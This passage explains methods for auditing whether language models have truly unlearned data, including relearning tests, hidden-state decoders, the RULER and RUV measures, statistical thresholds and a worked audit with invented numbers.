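Developers can also keep the material out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what existing post-training safeguards could withstand. They could still use this information when it appeared in the prompt. Filtering doesn't fix a model that has already learned the material, but it shows how a model without the knowledge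 behaves in a relearning test.

Other work also found an advantage in acting before or during pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a 1.8-billion-parameter model unlearned with RMU regained medical knowledge with 13 times fewer tokens than one trained with the relevant tokens removed, and that the gap grew with model size. *DETER* (2026) found that suppressing medical knowledge throughout pretraining more than doubled resistance to fine-tuning compared with filtering alone or RMU.

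Nobody appears to have published decoder tests on the distilled or filtered models. The closest evidence is in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, where the deeply unlearned GradDiff and RMU models had hidden-state scores close to the reference's and recovered almost nothing after fine-tuning.

### Why relearning speed needs a reference

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) that relearning speed depends on more than how much information a model contains. In a simplified version of one of their examples, an activation equals w·φ, where the feature φ is either +1 or −1 and always matches the label y. After unlearning, w is 0, so every activation is 0 and no decoder can beat guessing. With the loss ½(y − wφ)² and a step size of 1, one training step changes w to 1, and the activation again equals the label.

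A reference model that had never learned the labels would also start with w = 0 and learn them in one step. Fast relearning is therefore evidence of failed unlearning only if the reference model learns more slowly. Testing on facts unrelated to the retraining data avoids this problem, because training on one author's randomly chosen birthplace can't reveal another's.

Rosati and colleagues also rescaled some weights of the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* without changing their outputs. After 293 training updates, the rescaled filtered model answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the ordinary unfiltered model and 58.5% for the ordinary filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance.

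That conclusion is too strong, because the run was much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study and compared a sped-up filtered model with an ordinary unfiltered one. The filtered model still scored lower on questions outside the training set, at 54.0% against 60.0%, although that gap is uncertain with three runs per model.

The opposite manipulation matters more for an audit, because a provider could use it to make knowledge that remains in the weights look absent. A different rescaling reduced the unfiltered model's score on those questions from 60.0% to 42.7%, slightly below the ordinary filtered model's 45.3%. An auditor can guard against this by trying different rescalings, learning rates and optimisers on both the reference model and the unlearned model.

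### Combining the two results

In this table, a test is positive if the unlearned model scores clearly above the retrained reference after the same treatment:

| Reconstruction | Relearning | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The information remains and the model can readily use it again. Unlearning has probably failed. |
| Positive | Negative | A trace remains that this fine-tuning didn't reconnect to the output, or one of the tests is misleading. |
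| Negative | Positive | Unlearning has probably failed, and the decoder missed the information. |
| Negative | Negative | The results are consistent with removal, but another decoder or a different fine-tuning run might still recover something. |

When reconstruction recovers the information but relearning doesn't, the auditor should first check whether the decoder learned the answers from its own training data. If it didn't, the auditor should repeat the relearning with other data and settings. A provider who promised to delete a person's record has broken that promise if a sound decoder can recover the record, even when fine-tuning can't. For hazardous knowledge, resistance to relearning may matter more than whether a decoder can recover the information.

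When relearning recovers the information but the decoder does not, the decoder may have examined the wrong layer or relied on a representation that unlearning changed. The weights may also hold facts that the unlearned model no longer retrieves when asked about them, in which case no decoder could find them in those activations. Hidden-state scores are at best a rough guide to relearning. J-Access, for instance, helps predict how fast a model recovers but is little help in predicting which facts return.

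Two negative results are most convincing when the model still works well on retained material and the provider didn't train it against either test. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained PARS against decoders, for example, so its resistance to relearning on news text is better evidence of removal than a decoder's failure would be.

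## Setting baselines and reaching a verdict: a worked audit

If an auditor recovers 41 of 100 forgotten answers from an unlearned model, the residual score places that result on a scale from 0 (the retrained reference) to 1 (the original model). To reach a verdict, the auditor must also decide how far above 0 a score must be to count against the provider, and estimate how much the score could vary by chance.

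### Variation between retrained models

Training involves chance, so a single retrained reference is only one example of a model without the forget set. *AI Engram* (2026) compares models retrained with different random seeds and uses their similarity to each other as a realistic ceiling for an unlearned model.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models made-up facts, then repeated the training without the facts to be forgotten to produce a reference model. They built this reference three times for one model in each of five families. In the median family, the loss on 90% of the facts differed between builds by at most 0.93 nats, compared with 2.92 nats in the noisiest family. A one-nat gap between an unlearned model and the reference could therefore be a warning sign in one family but normal variation between builds in another.

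The auditor can measure this noise by training several reference models and scoring each one as if it were the model under audit. The reference models should use the original model's training settings. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) points out that a sensitive test will reject even a properly retrained model if its training settings differ from the reference's.

Matching the random seeds also helps, and is essential for some measures. Two networks with different starting weights can represent the same record along different coordinates, so comparing their activations directly may show a large but meaningless difference. Training a new decoder for each model avoids this problem, because each decoder learns its own model's coordinates.

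Testing an unlearning method in general requires more runs than testing one delivered model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, consider I original models trained from different seeds, with J unlearning runs on each. The average result has the variance

(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J),

where σ²_train is the variance due to the original model's seed and σ²_unlearn is the variance due to the unlearning run. For UNSIR's accuracy on a forgotten image class, their estimates average 38.6 and 22.9. Ten unlearning runs on one original model then give a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, while one run on each of ten original models gives 2.5. Many published comparisons use a single original model, so they may not predict how a method will do on the next one.

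### RULER: matching forgotten records to a reference

Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, compare hidden activations directly. For each record x, let s(x) be the cosine similarity between its activation in the unlearned model and its activation in the retrained reference, both taken from the layer before the output. Their main measure is

M2 = mean of s(x) over forgotten records − median of s(x) over retained records.

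If M2 is zero, the forgotten records match the reference as well as the retained ones do. A negative value means the forgotten records match it less well, which Cosma and Finke interpret as residual memorisation. Subtracting the retained records' similarity removes differences that affect the whole model.

The experiments used small networks and ten tabular datasets, including income, credit and heart disease records. The four unlearning methods were gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and further training on the retain set. Testing each method with forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% gave 12 conditions, each with ten seeds per dataset. All four methods passed the output tests on average. Membership inference stayed within five percentage points of chance, and accuracy on retained records held up.

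M2 was negative in all 12 conditions and significantly so in 10. The exceptions were gradient ascent with the two smaller forget sets. Cosma and Finke's main analysis, a mixed-effects model, accounts for the fact that ten runs on one dataset are not independent. The gaps were tiny, from −0.0008 to −0.0047, and Cosma and Finke say these gaps show no exploitable risk for a model that exposes only its outputs.

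The result also depends on subtracting the retained records' median from the forgotten records' mean. Cosma and Finke prefer the median because the retained records in these experiments have a tail of low values, which lowers their mean and can hide a real gap. But mixing the two statistics can also create a gap between identical groups. If both groups have similarities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.91, the mean is 0.97 and the median is 0.99, so M2 is −0.02. When Cosma and Finke subtracted the retained records' mean instead, the number of significant conditions on a simpler test that pools all runs fell from 12 to 3, and M2 changed sign in five conditions.

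To check the zero point, they applied M2 to pairs of retrained references, and the values centred on roughly zero. This is the right kind of check, but each pair used two different seeds, while the original model and the reference shared a seed in the main test. Nearly all similarities in the main test were also close to 1, so their tail could affect M2 differently there. A closer check would start two references from the same weights and vary only the remaining randomness.

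M2 is also limited in practice because most developers train on small batches. The main experiments processed the whole dataset at every training step. When Cosma and Finke used small batches instead, M2 became positive for three of the methods and was indistinguishable from zero for the fourth. They conclude that the change in batch order invalidates the comparison.

The second measure, M4, needs no reference. Inside the unlearned model, it computes how similar each forgotten record is to its nearest retained record, then ranks that similarity among the retained records' similarities to their own nearest neighbours. An average rank of 0.5 means that forgotten records are about as similar to their nearest retained records as retained records are to their own nearest neighbours. A higher rank suggests memorisation, and a lower one suggests that unlearning pushed the forgotten records away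 from the retained ones.

The right target for M4 after unlearning is the retrained reference's M4, which need not be 0.5. On the breast cancer dataset, M4 was about 0.60 after unlearning, but the reference gave similar values, so the dataset itself caused most of the deviation from 0.5. Using 0.5 as the target is also a problem for a network trained on photographs of faces. Its M4 was 0.94 before unlearning when the forget set was 1% of the data, and no method brought it to 0.5.

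### RUV: checking that a change took place

RUV, the verifier that Zhou and colleagues propose alongside their deceptive submissions, compares the original model with the unlearned one. It measures four kinds of change in each record's activations:

- **Activation route shift:** how far the set of strongly active coordinates changes.
- **Representation shift:** the cosine distance between the old and new activations.
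- **Neighbourhood persistence gap:** how many of the record's nearest neighbours change.
- **Manifold rank drop:** how much closeness to similar records declines, relative to what is normal in each model.

For each of four measures, RUV takes the average change in the forgotten records and subtracts the average change in an equal number of retained records. When the request concerns individual records, the retained records come from the same classes. To estimate how large a gap chance would produce, RUV shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times and recomputes all four gaps. It expresses each real gap in standard deviations of its shuffled values and keeps the second largest. The provider passes if this number exceeds a high percentile of the same number computed from the shuffles.

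For example, if the four gaps are 4.1, 2.9, 0.8 and 0.3 standard deviations, the score is 2.9, the second largest. This prevents one odd measurement from producing a pass, but a method can still pass if it affects only two of the measures. Each shuffle applies to all four measures at once, so the cutoff accounts for testing several measures.

Zhou and colleagues tested RUV on three image datasets with six unlearning methods, including full retraining. RUV was 98.9% accurate for requests to remove a class and 94.9% accurate for requests to remove individual records. It also rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions, whose hidden representations had not changed.

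Without the retained records, accuracy in one set of tests fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for records. RUV rejected most models that had only trained further, had unlearned the wrong records or had trained more on the records they were supposed to forget.

These accuracies measure how well RUV detects that a provider ran an unlearning procedure. RUV never compares the unlearned model with one that had not trained on the records. On CIFAR-10, it accepted 99.0% of the models that had unlearned a class with SalUn, and Zhou and colleagues count these acceptances as correct. In Gao and colleagues' probe test, however, SalUn had a residual score of 0.91 on a CIFAR-10 class. Both results can be right, because a forgotten class's activations can change a lot and still be easy to recognise.

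RUV can also miss incomplete deletion. When a provider removed only three quarters of the requested records before retraining, RUV still accepted the result 84% of the time for classes and 65% for individual records. A pass is good evidence that the provider targeted the right data, but the auditor needs a retrained reference to judge whether the provider did enough.

### Testing many layers

An auditor who tests 32 layers separately at the 5% level would get at least one false alarm 81% of the time if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower but still far above 5%. The auditor can avoid this problem by choosing one layer beforehand, using other people's data.

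If the auditor wants to test every layer, Holm's method keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. It sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. If that one passes, the next must be at most 0.05/31, and so on until one fails.

With too few facts, no result can pass. Yang and Yeung compare forgotten facts with facts the model never learned, using a test based on ranks. With m forgotten and n unseen facts, the smallest possible p-value is

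1 / C(m + n, m),

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose which m of the m + n positions the forgotten facts occupy. Four of each give 1/70, or 0.014. That could never satisfy Holm's method for 32 layers, even if the model remembered every fact perfectly. Sixteen unseen facts bring the minimum down to 1/4,845, or 0.0002.

Yang and Yeung had this problem when they tested 820 unlearned models in groups of 16 or 20. The test rejected none of the models when it used four unseen facts, but rejected 498 when it used 16. Adding unseen facts takes little work, because the auditor only has to run them through the model.

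### Fixing the threshold in advance

Xue and colleagues warn that a provider may report only the verification results that look good. An auditor who picks the threshold after seeing the score can similarly choose the verdict. The auditor should therefore record the questions, layer, decoder and threshold before anyone tests the unlearned model.

The auditor should first apply the rule to the original model, which should fail, and to a retrained reference, which should pass. Yang and Yeung's first rule required, among other things, a loss of at most 0.5 nats on retained facts. The retrained reference met the full rule in only 1 of 45 combinations of model and seed. Even the original model failed the requirement on retained facts in 41 of them, because it had never learned those facts that well. Without this check, Yang and Yeung might have blamed the unlearning methods for failing a test that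 the retrained reference almost never passed.

Setting the threshold from the noise alone can make it too lenient. Yang and Yeung's revised rule allowed differences as large as those between retrained references. It passed 38 of the 820 models, but 29 of these came from the family with the noisiest retraining. When they applied the threshold from the least noisy family to every model, only four passed. The threshold should therefore be based on how much residue would matter. If the noise is larger than that, the audit is inconclusive.

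A statistically insignificant difference doesn't show that two models are the same, because a small test can miss a real difference. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. Among the 322 models for which Yang and Yeung's rank test found no significant difference, only 28% tested as equivalent to models that had never learned the facts, with a margin of 0.93 nats.

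The unlearned model also has to be equivalent to the right model, which is the retrained reference. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested whether SalUn's way of choosing which weights to update matters by comparing it with updating randomly chosen weights and with updating all of them. On CIFAR-10, the forgotten class was equally recoverable from all three versions, but about 52 percentage points more recoverable than from the retrained reference.

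With a limit of 0.10, a rule for the residual score could look like this:

| 95% interval for the score | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 0.10 | More remains than the limit allows |
| Entirely between −0.10 and 0.10 | Equivalent to the reference on this test |
| Entirely below −0.10 | Over-unlearning |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

### When retraining is unaffordable

Retraining is often practical if the forgotten data was introduced during fine-tuning. Lanyon and colleagues report that fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU took about ten minutes.

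For data from pretraining, *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) suggests using the best available stand-in and stating what it does and doesn't approximate. One option is a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the forget set. Such a checkpoint also lacks everything the model learned later, including retained material that would have helped it guess, so its recovery rate may be too low and make the unlearned model look worse than it is.

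The auditor can also build a smaller replica by training two small models, one with the forget set and one without, and applying the provider's unlearning method to the first. This shows whether the method can work and whether the decoder can detect a failure. It doesn't give the reference rate for the large model, which may memorise more and guess better. The method may also work differently at another scale, as SCRUB did on small and large image datasets.

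The auditor can also invent people who don't appear in the training data, give them the same kinds of names and facts as the forgotten people, and ask the same questions about them. The decoder's accuracy on the invented people shows how often it is right by guessing alone. This works well for random facts such as insurance numbers, which can't be inferred from the retained data.

Unseen questions are a poor baseline when the retained data contain clues to the forgotten answers. On TOFU, Yang and Yeung found that a reference model retrained without the forgotten data had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 on unseen questions. Judged against the unseen questions, all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs appeared to have kept knowledge they should have lost, but even a perfectly unlearned model would have failed this test.

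They propose a check for such clues. The auditor takes a model from before the training, puts the relevant retained text in its prompt, and measures its loss on the forgotten fact. If the loss is nearly as low as the original model's, the fact can be inferred and twins are a poor baseline. In a controlled experiment, the gap between the two losses closely tracked the gap measured with a real retrained reference (rank correlation 0.97). The auditor needs to know which retained texts are relevant.

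Twins also need a decoder that works. Entrants in the SVELA shared task had to classify fictional people as retained, forgotten or never seen. Yassine, Ibrahim and Cagliero (2026), in *Ita-Lib at SVELA*, trained a small neural network on hidden activations and kept all questions about each person in the same cross-validation fold. Its F1 score for forgotten people was only 0.05 to 0.10, which they take as a sign that unlearning made the activations for these people resemble those for people the model had never seen.

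A weak classifier is the more likely explanation. Of the labelled examples, 65% were retained, 13% forgotten and 22% never seen. If the test set has a similar mix, guessing at random in those proportions would give F1 scores of about 0.65, 0.13 and 0.22. The classifier scored 0.61 to 0.68 on retained people and 0.21 to 0.23 on unseen ones, so it apparently couldn't tell even those two groups apart. Its failure to detect forgotten people therefore isn't evidence of forgetting.

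Some measures need only the unlearned model and records that the auditor knows were or were not in the training data. In *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) split the forget set into random halves and use HSIC to measure the dependence between the halves' activations. They do the same for a set known to have been in the training data and a set known not to have been. The model passes if the forget set's values are closer to those of the unseen set than to those of the training set.

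The measure needs many records. In a small image network retrained without 10% of CIFAR-10, it distinguished seen from unseen sets with an F1 score of 0.61 for sets of 400 images and 0.82 for sets of 2,000. One person's deletion request would usually involve far fewer records. A model could also be closer to "unseen" than to "seen" and still retain a good deal of information about the deleted records.

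It is also unclear what the measure detects. It pairs different records at random, so it can hardly reflect a link between particular records. It probably depends on how spread out the activations are, which an unlearning method could change without removing any facts.

### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A provider says it has removed the biographies of 20 fictitious authors from a language model. The auditor writes 100 questions, five about each author, and words them differently from the forget set because unlearning can be specific to the phrasing it trained on. Yang and Yeung found that even when models were close to the reference on the trained wordings, their loss on rephrased facts was still, on average, 2.82 nats below the never-learned level.

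The auditor trains a separate decoder for each model, leaving out the author it will be tested on, and uses other authors to choose the layer. The limit is a residual score of 0.10, and the verdicts are in the table above.

The original model yields 78 correct answers. Five reference models, retrained without the 20 authors, yield 16, 18, 19, 20 and 22. The auditor uses the median, 19, as the zero point. The other references then score between −0.05 and 0.05, so variation from ordinary retraining stays well within the limit.

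The next test uses 100 questions about 20 retained authors with similar biographies. The decoders recover 77 answers from the original model and 75 from the unlearned one. Decoding therefore works on the unlearned model, and the provider has not broadly damaged the model's knowledge of authors.

On the forgotten authors, the unlearned model yields 41 answers. The residual score is

(41 − 19) / (78 − 19) = 22/59 = 0.37.

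The answers are unevenly distributed:

| Number of authors | Original, correct per author | Unlearned, correct per author | Reference, correct per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

To get an interval, the auditor draws 20 authors at random from the list, allowing repeats, and computes the score from all of their answers. After 10,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the scores run from about 0.17 to 0.58.

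Drawing individual questions instead would give about 0.25 to 0.50, assuming that the models' correct answers overlap as much as possible. That interval is too narrow, because seven authors account for 21 of the 22 extra answers, and a different set of authors could easily have included four such authors or ten. The choice of reference matters less here, since the score would be 0.40 with 16 as the zero point and 0.34 with 22.

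The whole interval is above 0.10, so the verdict is that more remains than the limit allows. The auditor could write:

A decoder used the unlearned model's hidden activations to recover 41 of 100 answers about the 20 authors. It recovered 78 from the original model and 19 from a model retrained without these authors. The unlearned model therefore retains about 37% of the original model's advantage over the retrained model (95% interval: 17% to 58%), which exceeds the agreed limit of 10%. Nearly all of the excess comes from seven authors. This result applies to the tested version of the model and does not show that users can obtain the answers through ordinary prompts.

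The provider can start by investigating the seven authors. Five questions per author are too few for the auditor to conclude that the model completely forgot the other 13. A relearning test could show how easily the answers return.

Now suppose that the reference had answered 38 questions, two about most authors, because the retained biographies contain useful clues. The unlearned model still yields 41 answers, but the score becomes

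(41 − 38) / (78 − 38) = 3/40 = 0.075.

Resampling by author now gives an interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. The verdict changes to inconclusive, even though 0.075 is below the limit. The auditor could write that the test found no clear difference between the unlearned and retrained models but was too imprecise to rule out a residue of up to about 40%. It would be wrong to report that the provider had removed the biographies.

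More forgotten authors would narrow the interval. If the answers varied as much from author to author as they do here, the interval would need about 185 forgotten authors, nearly all of the authors in TOFU, to fit between −0.10 and 0.10, even if the score were exactly zero.

Choosing better questions would take less work. Facts that the reference can't guess widen the gap between the reference and the original model, so the same number of authors gives a more precise score. The auditor should choose these questions with one reference and compute the score with another, because selecting questions that a reference got wrong would make its recovery rate too low.
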